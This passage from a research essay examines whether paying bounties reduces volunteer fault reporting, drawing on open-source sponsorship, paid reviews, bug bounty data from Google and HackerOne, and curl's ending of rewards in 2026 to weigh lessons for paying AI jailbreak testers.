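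They then compared programmers who had received a first sponsorship with others who had signed up but were still waiting for one. Sponsored programmers created more new projects in the first month, but fewer after that. On average, they created 16% fewer than they otherwise would have. They also opened fewer "issues", public reports of problems in a project's code. The number of commits did not change significantly.

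In the open-source research, people who received money kept writing code but opened fewer issues, which are reports of problems. This may be the research's most worrying result for AI testing, because opening an issue is the closest thing programmers do to reporting a model flaw.

Conti and colleagues think that sponsorship may have crowded out intrinsic motivation. Their data fit at least as well with sponsorship diverting effort, since the programmers worked as much as before but on different things. Programmers who have promised their sponsors quick fixes have less time to start something new or look for faults elsewhere. Some may also have attracted sponsors because one of their projects had become popular, and a popular project needs more upkeep. The two groups followed similar trends before the first sponsorship, which makes the popularity explanation less likely but doesn't rule it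 out.

The researchers also considered whether the sums were insultingly small. GitHub matched donations during a programmer's first year in the scheme, up to $5,000 in total, so many people's income from the scheme roughly halved when the matching stopped. Their output did not fall any further. This counts against the idea that larger payments would have solved the problem, though for someone whose payments fell from $20 to $10 a month, the difference was probably never important.

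Medappa and Tunc, in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, similarly found that sponsorship changed what people do. It increased maintenance work on software but left the creation of new software largely unaffected. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, it reduced the number of questions and answers but didn't change how much people edited and reviewed others' posts. The loss of creative work was concentrated among those most involved in the open-source community. The two papers differ on whether sponsored programmers create less new software, but both find that money moves effort towards work that sponsors are likely to want. A developer that paid testers without telling them what to test might still get fewer surprising findings.

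### The Debian dispute

None of these GitHub studies measured how unpaid programmers reacted when others received money. The best-known case is the dispute over Dunc-Tank, a group of prominent Debian developers that paid the project's two release managers in 2006. People made many claims about it at the time but measured very little.

Before any money was paid, the Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum warned that research showed "sometimes, paying volunteers decreases the overall participation", according to lisah's *Proposal to Fund Debian Sparks Debate*. Raphaël Hertzog, a member of Dunc-Tank, replied that the opposite was true, because many Debian developers are motivated by seeing the project move forward. In effect, he predicted that paying two people would lead the rest to contribute more. Byfield reported that opponents later tried to remove Debian's elected leader over a conflict of interest,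 but the vote failed.

When the release missed its December date, eWeek's *Disgruntled Debian Developers Delay Etch* (2006) reported that some developers had "deliberately slowed down their work". Its source was a blog post by Andreas Barth, one of the two paid managers, who had written only that some people had drastically reduced their involvement. According to a reader's comment on OSNews (2007), Barth later objected that the press version "doesn't reflect what I said". The comment is a poor source, but it is consistent with the words eWeek itself quoted.

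Barth also wrote that the withdrawal happened "way before" he started full-time. Dunc-Tank had planned to pay his colleague in October and Barth in November, so some people may have cut back when they heard of the plan, before either manager was paid. They may also have had other reasons. *Debian etch*, a Debian developer's slide deck from February 2007, lists demotivated developers, time wasted in discussions and bottlenecks in the project's infrastructure among the problems with the release.

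A group of angry opponents, mostly in France according to Tay, set up a rival project called Dunc-Bank, which tried to delay the release by reporting as many faults as it could. According to the slides, this improved quality by exposing hidden faults. It also makes the falling count of release-blocking faults, which seems to be the only thing anyone measured, harder to interpret, because the protesters were adding to the list while the paid managers were shortening it. Unusually, paying some people caused others to look for more flaws without pay, though few developers would want to rely on volunteers motivated by spite.

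Companies including HP and Canonical already employed Debian developers to work on Debian, and other members mostly approved. People were probably upset about Dunc-Tank less because of the money than because a few prominent insiders had decided who deserved it. A private contract with two well-known jailbreakers might draw the same complaint, while a bounty that anyone can win avoids it.

### Twenty-five cents for a review

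Online product reviewers also report on companies' products without pay, and there are far more of them than people who write open-source software. Reviewing takes much less skill than testing a model. But like jailbreaking on Twitter, it has an audience, and a small group of enthusiasts does much of the work.

Sun, Dong and McIntyre (2016), in *Motivation of User-Generated Content Contribution*, studied a Beijing shopping website where members could befriend each other and review local services such as pottery studios and dance schools. The site automatically sent each review to the reviewer's friends. Reviews were declining, so the site announced that from 1 January 2010 it would give a credit worth about $0.25 for each review. The researchers followed 878 active members who had joined before that date, so the sample excludes anyone who joined because of the reward.

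Reviews fell by 44% between the four weeks before the change and the four weeks after. Members with few connections had written very few reviews before the change and wrote about fifteen times as many after it. Well-connected members, the 65 of 878 with more than five friends on the site, wrote 90% fewer. They had been the site's most productive reviewers, so their decline outweighed the gain from everyone else.

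Review quality fell among members with no friends on the site, the group that wrote more reviews. Two assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study rated 1,500 reviews on a scale from 1 to 7. In this group, the average rating for effort fell from 4.82 to 4.46 and the average for helpfulness from 5.39 to 4.92. The site paid for any review, regardless of quality. Among members who had friends, neither rating changed significantly, so those who kept writing took as much care as before.

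Sun and colleagues studied a change on a live site, not a randomised experiment, and they acknowledge that they had no control group. Something else that happened in the same week might therefore explain the results. One of their checks makes this less likely. The site didn't pay for posts in its discussion forum, where well-connected members became slightly more active and members without friends became less active. If the well-connected members had simply been losing interest in the site, they should have posted less in the forum too. Another check, a separate analysis of members without friends, is less reassuring because the text describes the effect of the reward as positive while the table gives it a minus sign.

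Bénabou and Tirole's image model predicts this pattern, because a member with many friends has the most to lose if they start to suspect that she reviews pottery studios for the money. But the reward was also tiny, and members with a larger audience may have felt more insulted by it. The study can't separate these explanations, because every member got the same offer.

Sun and colleagues advise websites to offer money privately, and only to members with few connections. But in *Paying online community members to write product reviews backfires badly* (2017), McIntyre warns that heavy reviewers might find this unfair and stop writing if they learned of it. That would be much like the reaction at Debian.

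The loss of well-connected reviewers is a concern for AI developers because the community of public jailbreakers also depended on very few people. But payment damages a reviewer's credibility more than a tester's. A reader can't check whether a paid reviewer enjoyed a pottery class, whereas an engineer can test a reported jailbreak by pasting it into the model.

Payment may also affect what people do later without pay. Qiao, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Financial Incentives Dampen Altruism in Online Prosocial Contributions*. An earlier version, *Incentive Provision and Pro-Social Behaviors*, used Amazon reviews, matching similar people and then applying difference-in-differences, as in the Canadian plasma study. According to a summary by NUS Computing, the lead author's department, the team found that paying people for some reviews had a negative effect on the unpaid reviews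 they wrote afterwards. This comes closer to testing motivational crowding out than the GitHub studies do, because it looks at the same people's work when no money is on offer. But it wasn't a randomised experiment, so people who accept payment for reviews may differ from those who don't in ways that matching can't remove.

The same team looked for a remedy in *Mitigating the Adverse Effect of Monetary Incentives on Voluntary Contributions Online* (2021). In randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, combining payment with a goal or a challenge helped to produce good reviews. A bounty for a universal jailbreak already sets a hard challenge, so it may avoid some of the carelessness that the Beijing site got by paying for any review. But people use Mechanical Turk to earn money, so the experiments are better evidence about getting good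 work from paid testers than about keeping volunteers. The team has not yet found a way to prevent the harm to people's later unpaid reviews.

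## Who responds when bug bounties pay more

People who look for faults in ordinary software do much the same job as AI testers. They attack someone else's product, and most of their attempts fail. For years they usually reported what they found for free, until software companies gradually began to pay. That change is the nearest precedent for AI developers now paying outside testers, although nobody ran it as an experiment.

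### "No More Free Bugs"

Until the late 2000s, software companies almost never paid the security researchers who examined their products, according to Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors*. Some researchers had day jobs and did this work on the side. Others worked for security firms that used the discoveries to advertise themselves.

At a Vancouver conference in March 2009, the researcher Charlie Miller gave a talk while two colleagues, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov, held up a cardboard sign that read "No More Free Bugs". A few weeks later Miller (2009), in *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, urged everyone on a security mailing list to stop giving their work away, arguing that companies would never appreciate it while it was free.

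Part of the grievance was about other people's pay. In Duo's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, an oral history of bug bounties, Miller recalls that the software companies' own employees were paid for exactly the same work. This is a spillover, though from salaries instead of bounties. Dai Zovi had a simpler reason, asking in Kaplan's *Software bug researchers hunt green* why he would volunteer to look for a browser bug on a nice, sunny day.

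*Hugs Not Bugs* (Sutton, 2009) describes an opposing camp who felt that researchers had a moral obligation to hand over what they found. Another researcher, Julien Tinnes, told Miller that he could understand selling a bug but not trying to persuade everyone else not to report theirs. Miller replied that more people would look for bugs and report them if they were paid cash instead of being credited in an advisory.

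The big software companies' bounties can't have caused this revolt, because most of them came later. Google began paying for faults in its Chrome browser in 2010, Facebook followed in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013. Netscape and Mozilla were exceptions, having paid small rewards earlier. But two brokers, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, were already buying faults from the people who found them and passing them on to the software makers. Miller said in an interview quoted by Threatpost that these programmes had given bugs a clear market value. A researcher who knows that a fault would sell for $5,000 may feel that reporting it for free gives that money away. The brokers may therefore have weakened the volunteer norm, although the resentment of salaried staff would have existed without them.

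It is hard to tell how far the norm had weakened. Krebs on Security (2010) counted about 175 security flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2009, of which 62 had come through the two brokers. Yet Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounties, writes in Luta Security's *Celebrating 10 Years of Microsoft's Bug Bounties* (2023) that around 2010 the company was still receiving several hundred thousand free bug reports a year. Few of those reports can have described a serious flaw, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that free reporting continued on a large scale while researchers sold much of the most valuable work.

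Moussouris later showed Microsoft's leaders that brokers were reporting more faults in Internet Explorer than researchers were reporting directly. Microsoft then opened a bounty for the browser's new version. In the first thirty days it received 18 reports of medium to high severity for less than $28,000, and direct reports again outnumbered those from brokers. The bounty mostly won back researchers whom brokers were already paying, so it tells us little about volunteers.

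The campaign may have had some effect. "A lot of people I talked to really did stop reporting bugs," Miller told Duo. But about nine months later he concluded that it hadn't worked, because the companies were delighted to have fewer bugs to fix. Their software also looked safer to anyone who judged it by the number of fixes. This is only Miller's recollection, and nobody seems to have counted how many people stopped reporting. If volunteers stopped testing AI models, developers could easily mistake the drop in reports for an improvement in the models.

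An unpaid reporting channel can miss many faults, as Facebook found. In the year before its bounty, the company invited free reports and also paid for 52 penetration tests, which turned up about 80 faults. It launched the bounty on a Friday, in time for that year's DEF CON conference, and had some 300 confirmed faults by Monday morning, according to Alex Rice, then its security manager, in Duo's *Uprising in the Valley*. Some people may have withheld faults they had already found until somebody paid. The payments may also have affected volunteers' enthusiasm, but they didn't reduce the number of reports Facebook received.

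### What Google got for tripling its top reward

Google's bug bounty offers much better data. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010, the first substantial change in more than a decade. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) compares the faults that outsiders reported in the 18 months before the increase with those they reported in the six months after it. Wang, Banchio and their colleagues are affiliated with Google, which gave them access to private records covering 957 faults and 487 researchers. They removed duplicates and faults found through special grants and events.

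Outsiders reported 35.38 faults a month before the increase and 48.33 after it, a rise of 12.94 before rounding, or about 37%. The average payment per fault went from $1,507 to $4,175, a rise of 177%. Elasticity is the first percentage divided by the second:

37 / 177 ≈ 0.21

So for every 10% that the average payment rose, the number of faults rose by about 2%. An elasticity above 1 would mean that the number of faults rose proportionally faster than the payment. The best faults did pass that mark:

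| Type of fault | Faults a month before | Faults a month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.38 | 48.33 | 0.206 (0.088 to 0.451) |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| "High merit", meaning that reviewers marked the report as exceptional | 1.50 | 4.67 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| In the most sensitive systems, which Google calls Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

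A low elasticity makes extra faults expensive, because a company also pays the higher rate for faults it would have heard about anyway. Google's monthly bill, estimated by multiplying the number of faults by the average payment, rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. The increase works out to roughly $11,500 for each additional fault. Some of the extra money paid for more valuable faults, so Google may still consider it well spent.

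The very large figure for Tier 0 rests on few cases. The monthly rates work out at six faults in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. Google also reorganised its public reward table at the same time, so part of the jump could come from reviewers sorting faults differently. The high-merit result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on tiers, although its interval includes values well below 1.

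It is less certain that the increase led researchers to report more faults overall. The difference between the two averages is statistically significant, but when Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, they estimated 10 extra faults a month, with an interval from 8 fewer to 28 more. They also repeated the analysis without faults in Google's cloud products, which had made up roughly 40% of the total and got a separate, newly advertised programme that October. The overall rise disappeared, but the rise in Tier 0 and high-merit faults remained. These results suggest that paying more brought Google better reports, and possibly more of them.

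The elasticity of 0.206 is inexact because the average payment depends on which faults people report as well as on the reward rates. In two other Google programmes, the average rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although the rates had not changed. Part of the 177% rise may therefore also come from a change in the mix of faults reported.

### Veterans and newcomers

Much of the improvement came from people who had reported to Google before. They contributed significantly more of the Tier 0 and high-merit faults after rewards increased. They may already have been able to find such faults and decided that the higher rewards made the search worth their time.

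Faults in Google's ordinary applications, Tier 2, fell from about 29% of the total to about 14%, and from around ten a month to around seven, even though Google had raised many of the rewards for that tier too. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers switched from middling targets to the most valuable ones, and that Google might be better off, since middling faults also take staff time to check. This diversion happened within a paid programme, and an AI developer that sharply raised its reward for biology jailbreaks should expect testers to move away from its other targets in the same way. Volunteers could also be drawn away from their own projects, which offer no reward for staying.

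After Google raised its rewards, about as many people as before sent in their first report each month, and most of them still never found a genuine fault. But these newcomers included a small group who were unusually productive in their first six months. None of that group had come from another Google programme. They may have come from other companies' bounties, or they may have worked harder than earlier newcomers because the rewards were higher. Google's records don't show which explanation is right.

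Wang and colleagues think that two kinds of people report faults. Professionals earn a good part of their income this way and look for faults where the rewards are higher. Incidental researchers, the majority, come across a fault while using a product or look for faults as a hobby. The reward has to be large enough to make writing a report worthwhile for them, but raising it further hardly affects them. If hobbyists who test chatbots behave the same way, a higher bounty would bring in more professionals without attracting or driving away many hobbyists. However, Wang and colleagues inferred the two types from how many faults each person reported, and nobody asked the researchers about their motives.

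The two programmes with unchanged rewards offer a limited test of whether higher rewards elsewhere pulled people out of less lucrative work. Reports to these programmes rose from 14.88 faults a month to 16.5, when diversion should have reduced them. But the programmes covered abuse of Google's services and open-source software, which call for different knowledge, and very few people worked on both those and the main programme. A tester of AI models can switch subjects much more easily. Money does seem to have diverted people within the main programme. In December 2024, Google offered a large grant to a small group of top researchers, which drew their attention away from ordinary reporting.

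The study's greatest limitation on the question of crowding out is that everyone in Google's data was reporting to a programme that pays. Suppose a student used to report faults to Google for fun, felt that the larger rewards had turned it into a business, and started posting them on a blog or gave up. Google's data would show one fewer researcher in a month when the total went up. Someone who had never reported to Google and lost interest on hearing about the $101,010 would not appear at all. The study can therefore show that higher pay does not reduce the supply of paid reports, but not what happens to unpaid work.

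### What a low elasticity means

An earlier study, *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), found almost the same figure using very different data. It estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, based on more than 3,800 monthly records from August 2014 to January 2020. The records came from HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations and employed Ng. Firms that get few reports might raise their rewards to attract more, which would make high rewards look ineffective, so the study used statistical methods meant to separate cause from effect.

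Sridhar and Ng took this as a sign that hackers are largely motivated by things other than money. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that reputation is the part of the reward that matters. Neither conclusion follows from the elasticity alone. Suppose a product has ten faults that its hunters can find, and they already find nine. Tripling the reward can add only one fault, an increase of 11% for a 200% rise in pay, so the elasticity can't exceed 0.06 even if every hunter works purely for money. The Google results fit this explanation quite well, because the response was weak for faults in general and strong for the hardest ones, where presumably more remained to be found.

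Elasticity also can't measure the change that matters most to volunteers, from no payment to some payment, because the percentage increase from $0 to $250 is undefined. Frey and Goette's Swiss volunteers worked less when they were paid than when they were unpaid, but more as the payment grew, so they would have had a positive elasticity at every level of pay above zero. A developer could therefore find that each increase in its bounty brings in more reports and still have lost volunteers when it opened the bounty.

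HackerOne's data also bear on whether new bounty programmes take reports from existing ones, but the question is still open. Sridhar and Ng found no evidence that they do. Sridhar's thesis, an earlier version of the same project also called *Hacking for Good*, found that they do. So did a study by Maillart and colleagues, although Sridhar and Ng point out that companies may open new programmes when existing ones are getting plenty of reports, which would distort the comparison.

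New hunters can leave existing ones worse off even if the total number of reports doesn't fall. Usually only the first person to report a fault is paid, so when more people are searching, each runs a greater risk of working unpaid. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* cites research by Zrahia and colleagues, who found that an influx of hunters during the COVID-19 pandemic reduced expected rewards in this way. Lower expected rewards would not bother a volunteer who doesn't want the money, but the added competition might bother one who wants credit for being first.

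### What bounty hunters say they want

If reputation were the main attraction, hunters ought to rank it highly. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 hunters to list whatever affected their participation, then asked 159 to rate the items on that list. They also interviewed 24. From the ratings they calculated a "worth", π, for each benefit. The probability that a hunter rates benefit j above benefit k is then

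π_j / (π_j + π_k)

Money had the highest worth, at 0.191, and learning came next at 0.170. The chance of a hunter preferring money to learning is therefore 0.191 / 0.361, or 53%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Money beats the other benefits more clearly:

| Benefit | Worth | Chance that money ranks above it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 58% |
| Protection from legal action | 0.118 | 62% |
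| Flexible work | 0.095 | 67% |
| Career | 0.091 | 68% |
| Community | 0.071 | 73% |
| Altruism | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% |
| Merchandise and other gifts | 0.013 | 94% |

Enjoyment ranks third, so people who hunt bugs for money generally still enjoy it. Reputation ranks near the bottom, which counts against it as an explanation for the low elasticity. People may understate how much reputation matters to them because wanting to be admired sounds vain, but wanting money isn't especially flattering to admit either.

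These hunters differ from the jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, who mostly tested for fun and often mentioned credit. But money may not have changed anyone's motives. Akgul and colleagues recruited most of the 159 by writing to people who had recently published a report on HackerOne or its rival Bugcrowd, and people who dislike working for bounties would rarely be in that group.

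Eight of the 24 people interviewed said something else mattered more to them than money. One reported faults to make companies secure, whether or not anybody paid. Another sometimes looked for programmes that paid nothing, because faults were easy to find there.

Companies that ran early bounties also believed money wasn't enough. Chris Evans, who launched Google's bounty for Chrome, told Duo that hackers are motivated by conversation and by having their work taken seriously, so Google let them publish what they found and put them in touch with its engineers. At Yahoo, Ramses Martinez used to thank people who reported bugs with T-shirts he bought himself, and some of those people asked for a letter to show their boss.

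### Whether higher pay attracts less public-spirited people

Google's higher rewards attracted some very capable newcomers, but capable people may care less about the public. None of the bounty studies measured whether they do. Two field experiments on recruiting health workers did, and their results differed.

In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied how much applicants expected to earn in a new job as a health promoter in Ugandan villages. Higher expected pay attracted more applicants, but because the job was new, people also took the pay as a sign that the work did less good for the community. Those with the strongest wish to help were less likely to apply, which was a loss because the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and did better work.

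Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, ran a similar test in Zambia, where two of them had also run the experiment with hairdressers. Some districts advertised a new health job by stressing career prospects, and others by stressing service to the community. The career advertisements attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the most talented applicants, who got the jobs, were equally public-spirited in both groups. Recruits from the districts that stressed careers performed better than the other recruits, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25%.

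The two experiments tested different incentives, higher pay in one and a career in the other. But the Zambian result also suggests that recruiting less public-spirited applicants does little harm when the employer can pick the best of them. A bounty makes this selection automatically, because it pays only people who find something. It can't, however, bring back a public-spirited tester who saw a $50,000 reward, assumed that the developer was already handling the problem, and spent her weekends on something else.

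A fault report is just as useful from someone who wants money as from someone who wants to help, but a tester who works for money may not report a fault when nobody is paying. One year, Miller had two ways of breaking into Apple's Safari browser at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, and found out shortly beforehand that the rules let him win only once. He could have told Apple about the second for free, but he told Duo that he saw little in it for him personally. He kept it and won the next year's contest with it. In the meantime, anyone else who discovered the same fault could have used it. AI bounties cover only a small part of what can go wrong with a model, so it matters a good deal whether testers will report faults that earn them nothing.

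### Unpaid reporting next to paid reporting

Many people still report software faults without pay. The US Defense Department has had an unpaid disclosure channel since November 2016, the same year it ran Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty. The channel handled its 50,000th report in March 2024. In late 2019, the Department of Homeland Security told other federal agencies to set up disclosure policies, according to Sridhar and Ng.

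The Defense Department's channel survives alongside bounties partly because it offers things that hunters value besides money. It gives them legal permission to test an enormous range of systems, which makes it a good place to learn. One hunter interviewed by Akgul and colleagues named the department as an example of a target with many possibilities. Some people probably use the channel to build a record that will get them invited to private, paid programmes. In that case the bounties support the unpaid work, and these volunteers would lose interest if the paid programmes closed.

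The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), founded in 2019, relies more directly on public spirit. Its volunteers scan the internet for systems with dangerous faults and warn the owners for free. In April 2021 they told Kaseya, an American software company, about seven faults in a product that businesses use to manage other companies' computers. Kaseya was still fixing them that July when criminals used one to spread ransomware to hundreds of businesses. Much of DIVD's work is warning thousands of separate owners about the same fault, work that no single company has much reason to pay for.

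Both organisations show that unpaid work can survive once a field starts paying. Security researchers have been able to choose between brokers, bounties and salaries for around twenty years, and some still give their findings away. Bounties may still reduce volunteering, since nobody knows how many reports the two organisations would get if no paid programmes existed.

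## What happens when rewards stop or reviewers are overwhelmed

Somebody has to read every report, whether or not it earns a reward. In 2025 and 2026 this became a serious problem for bug bounties because AI models had made plausible reports very easy to write. Several organisations cut their rewards or stopped paying. One of them, the open-source project curl, ended its bounty but kept accepting reports, which gives a rare chance to see what people do when payment stops.

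### What a weak report costs

A bounty attracts people who have found a fault and people who are trying their luck. Someone who cares only about money will send a report whenever the reward multiplied by the chance of winning it is greater than the value of the time and money spent on the report. curl paid about $1,150 on average for a confirmed fault. If a report took an afternoon of work worth $115, the sender needed at least a one-in-ten chance of being right. If an AI model writes the report for a dollar, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough, so the same reward that once attracted careful work now also attracts guesses.

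When fewer reports are real, the people who triage (sort and check) them spend more time finding each real fault. If 15% of reports are real, a team reads about 7 to find one real fault. If only 5% are real, it reads about 20. At two hours per report, the time per real fault rises from about 13 hours to 40.

A bounty can reduce the number of faults a team finds even while it increases the number that people report. Suppose volunteers send a team 20 reports a week, 3 of which describe real faults, and the team has time to read only 20. A bounty then brings in 60 more reports a week, 1 of which describes a real fault. If the team picks 20 of the 80 at random, it will find one fault a week on average, instead of three.

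Two hours is an assumption, but a plausible one. In December 2023 Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, got a well-written report of a memory fault that did not exist. He read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the problem, questioned the sender repeatedly, and closed the report that afternoon. In the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he put the work at hours to days per report and noted that better reports take longer. The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, a firm that sells security software, in which an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reading them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as producing them.

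In open-source software, many of the people who read reports are volunteers, so paying for reports can exhaust people who were never offered a reward and never looked for faults.

### curl stops paying

curl is a tool for transferring data that runs inside phones, cars, televisions and most online services. Its bounty opened in April 2019 on HackerOne, and for years it worked well. By about the end of 2023 the project had received 415 reports and confirmed 64 of them as vulnerabilities, or 15%. Another 77 described ordinary bugs. Some people had always sent in rubbish in the hope of a few dollars, but it was easy to spot.

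In 2025 the share of reports that were confirmed fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed "AI slop" (reports that a model had largely made up) and a decline in human-written reports. He also suggested that bug hunters might already have found the easy flaws. The rewards ended on 31 January 2026, after the programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

| Period | Reward | Where people reported | Reports | Share confirmed |
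|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | Yes | HackerOne | 415 in total | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | No | HackerOne | More than one a day | No figure |
| July 2026 | No | Closed | None accepted | – |
| First week of August 2026 | No | HackerOne | 7 | 1 of 7 |
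| One week in October 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 10 a day | No figure |

Report quality recovered quickly. Less than three months after the rewards ended, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, although nearly every report now involved AI. According to a later post by Stenberg, about 43% of reports in 2026 identified ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Including confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly six in ten reports identified a real problem, compared with about a third in the bounty's first years.

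The workload grew even as the reports improved. According to Stenberg, a team of seven maintainers handled the three or four reports a week that the project was getting in 2025. By late May 2026 it was getting more than one a day. Assuming two hours per report, the time spent per real fault had dropped by about two-thirds since 2025, but the total time had doubled. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all his days on these reports and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. At the same two hours each, ten reports a day would take 140 hours a week, or 20 hours for each of the seven maintainers.

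The maintainers closed the reporting channel for all of July. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how they went back to features they had been neglecting and remembered why they enjoyed open source. The flood of reports had been crowding out their enjoyment, even though nobody was paying them for each report they read.

The maintainers expected a backlog when they reopened. The first report arrived within 30 minutes, but only seven came that week, according to Stenberg's weekly emails for August 2026. At more than one report a day, findings saved up during July would have produced over thirty. Researchers may have gone to other projects, or they may only run their tools on targets that are open. Either way, the supply of reports seems to depend partly on where people are looking.

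By October the load had become too much again. In his *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg reported about ten new reports a day in the preceding days. Two days later the project began handling low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, as he had announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). He hoped that outsiders would help to judge and fix them, and accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit them.

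### Why the reports kept coming

People kept reporting faults to curl without pay. If useful reporters had come only for the money, or if nearly seven years of rewards had destroyed people's willingness to help for free, curl should have learned of far fewer real faults. It announced 10 vulnerabilities in its September release and 22 in October's. An earlier release that summer had 18, a record at the time, according to the security firm AISLE. The three releases total 50, compared with 87 during the entire bounty program, though curl's maintainers may have found some of the 50.

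But AI tools improved just as the money stopped. When someone on Mastodon asked Stenberg why the quality of reports had risen so suddenly, he answered, "We changed nothing, the tooling changed." The improvement had started before the bounty closed. According to *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025, people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then waiting for publication. In April, more than twenty other open-source projects told Stenberg that they were also getting more reports of decent quality. curl would probably have seen a rise in decent reports whatever it did about rewards, and might have seen a bigger one if it had kept paying.

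The drop in February is no easier to interpret. curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub the day after it stopped paying, and Stenberg warned in *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 that the move might explain the lower numbers. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Comparing January with April removes the difference in platform, but the tools were improving over those three months.

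Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of why curl attracted so much slop, but his own evidence only partly supports this. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volume stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Since they all paid, something else must have set curl apart, possibly its fame. Rewards may have been necessary for the increase but not enough to cause it.

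Some of the reporters curl didn't pay were paid by their employers, who got publicity or a demonstration of their products. AISLE advertised that it had found 6 of the record release's 18 vulnerabilities, more than any other security organisation, and it later supplied most of a long queue of reports that Stenberg described in *Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026. An engineer from Trail of Bits, another security firm, spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. By *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. An Anthropic employee found the most serious fault of the year. Most other reporters were strangers using pseudonyms, so nobody can say how many were hobbyists.

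Attention may have drawn more reports than money had. On 11 May Stenberg announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had found a single vulnerability in curl. AISLE credits his post with setting off a wave of research. Three days later, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as used to arrive in two months two years earlier, according to *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026. A claim that the best AI had found almost nothing is an obvious challenge to anyone who wants to show off a tool or a skill.

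Stopping a reward also doesn't simply undo the effects of starting one. Someone who gave up reporting to curl in 2019 because the bounty made it feel like a business has little reason to return seven years later, and may not have heard that the bounty closed. Someone who had counted on being paid may feel let down and work carelessly, as the cookie tasters in Esteves-Sorenson and Broce's experiment seemed to. The people reporting in 2026 may instead be newcomers who first tried when the tools made it easy. We can't distinguish these groups using curl's totals.

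### GitHub pays less and Google closes a door

GitHub dealt with the same pressure by making its rewards more selective. GitHub's *Raising the bar* first required a working demonstration of harm. It welcomed AI tools as long as people checked the output, and replaced cash with merchandise for findings that led to a fix but posed no significant risk. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) then split the bounty in two from 27 July.

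| Severity of the fault | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's new public rewards are at most half the old ones at every severity level, and a critical fault used to earn at least $20,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A researcher qualifies for the invitation-only programme with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings.

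GitHub also limits people without a sufficient record on HackerOne to four initial reports. We can roughly estimate the effect by assuming that each report has the same independent chance of being valid. Somebody whose reports are right half the time has a 94% chance of at least one valid report in four. At curl's usual validity rate of 15% the chance is 48%, and at its 2025 rate of 5% it is 19%. The limit separates careful people from careless ones, but it will also turn away many honest beginners. It will hardly affect a hobbyist who finds one odd thing a year, though she would notice faster replies, which are one of the things GitHub hopes to achieve.

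Google went further and stopped accepting reports of faults in its open-source products from 1 October 2026. It had paid between $100 and $31,337 for such reports. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid. The freeze doesn't cover reports submitted earlier or attacks on the supply chain (how software is built and distributed). Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

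Google had already tried milder measures, but they were not enough. In March, it had demanded stronger proof for some reports and dropped rewards for some less important faults, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. SecurityWeek reported that Google had also cut many rewards for faults in its Chrome browser, some to a tenth of their old level. Only two years earlier, it had been raising rewards elsewhere.

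Google's freeze is weaker evidence about volunteers than curl's decision, because Google closed its reporting channel as well as stopping payments, so people willing to report product faults for free can't do so there. The file-sharing software company Nextcloud is a better comparison with curl. It suspended payments in April but still evaluates valid reports and credits the people who send them, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Nextcloud's results would be a useful check on curl's, especially because Nextcloud, unlike curl, had not spent nearly seven years as a famous target for AI tools.

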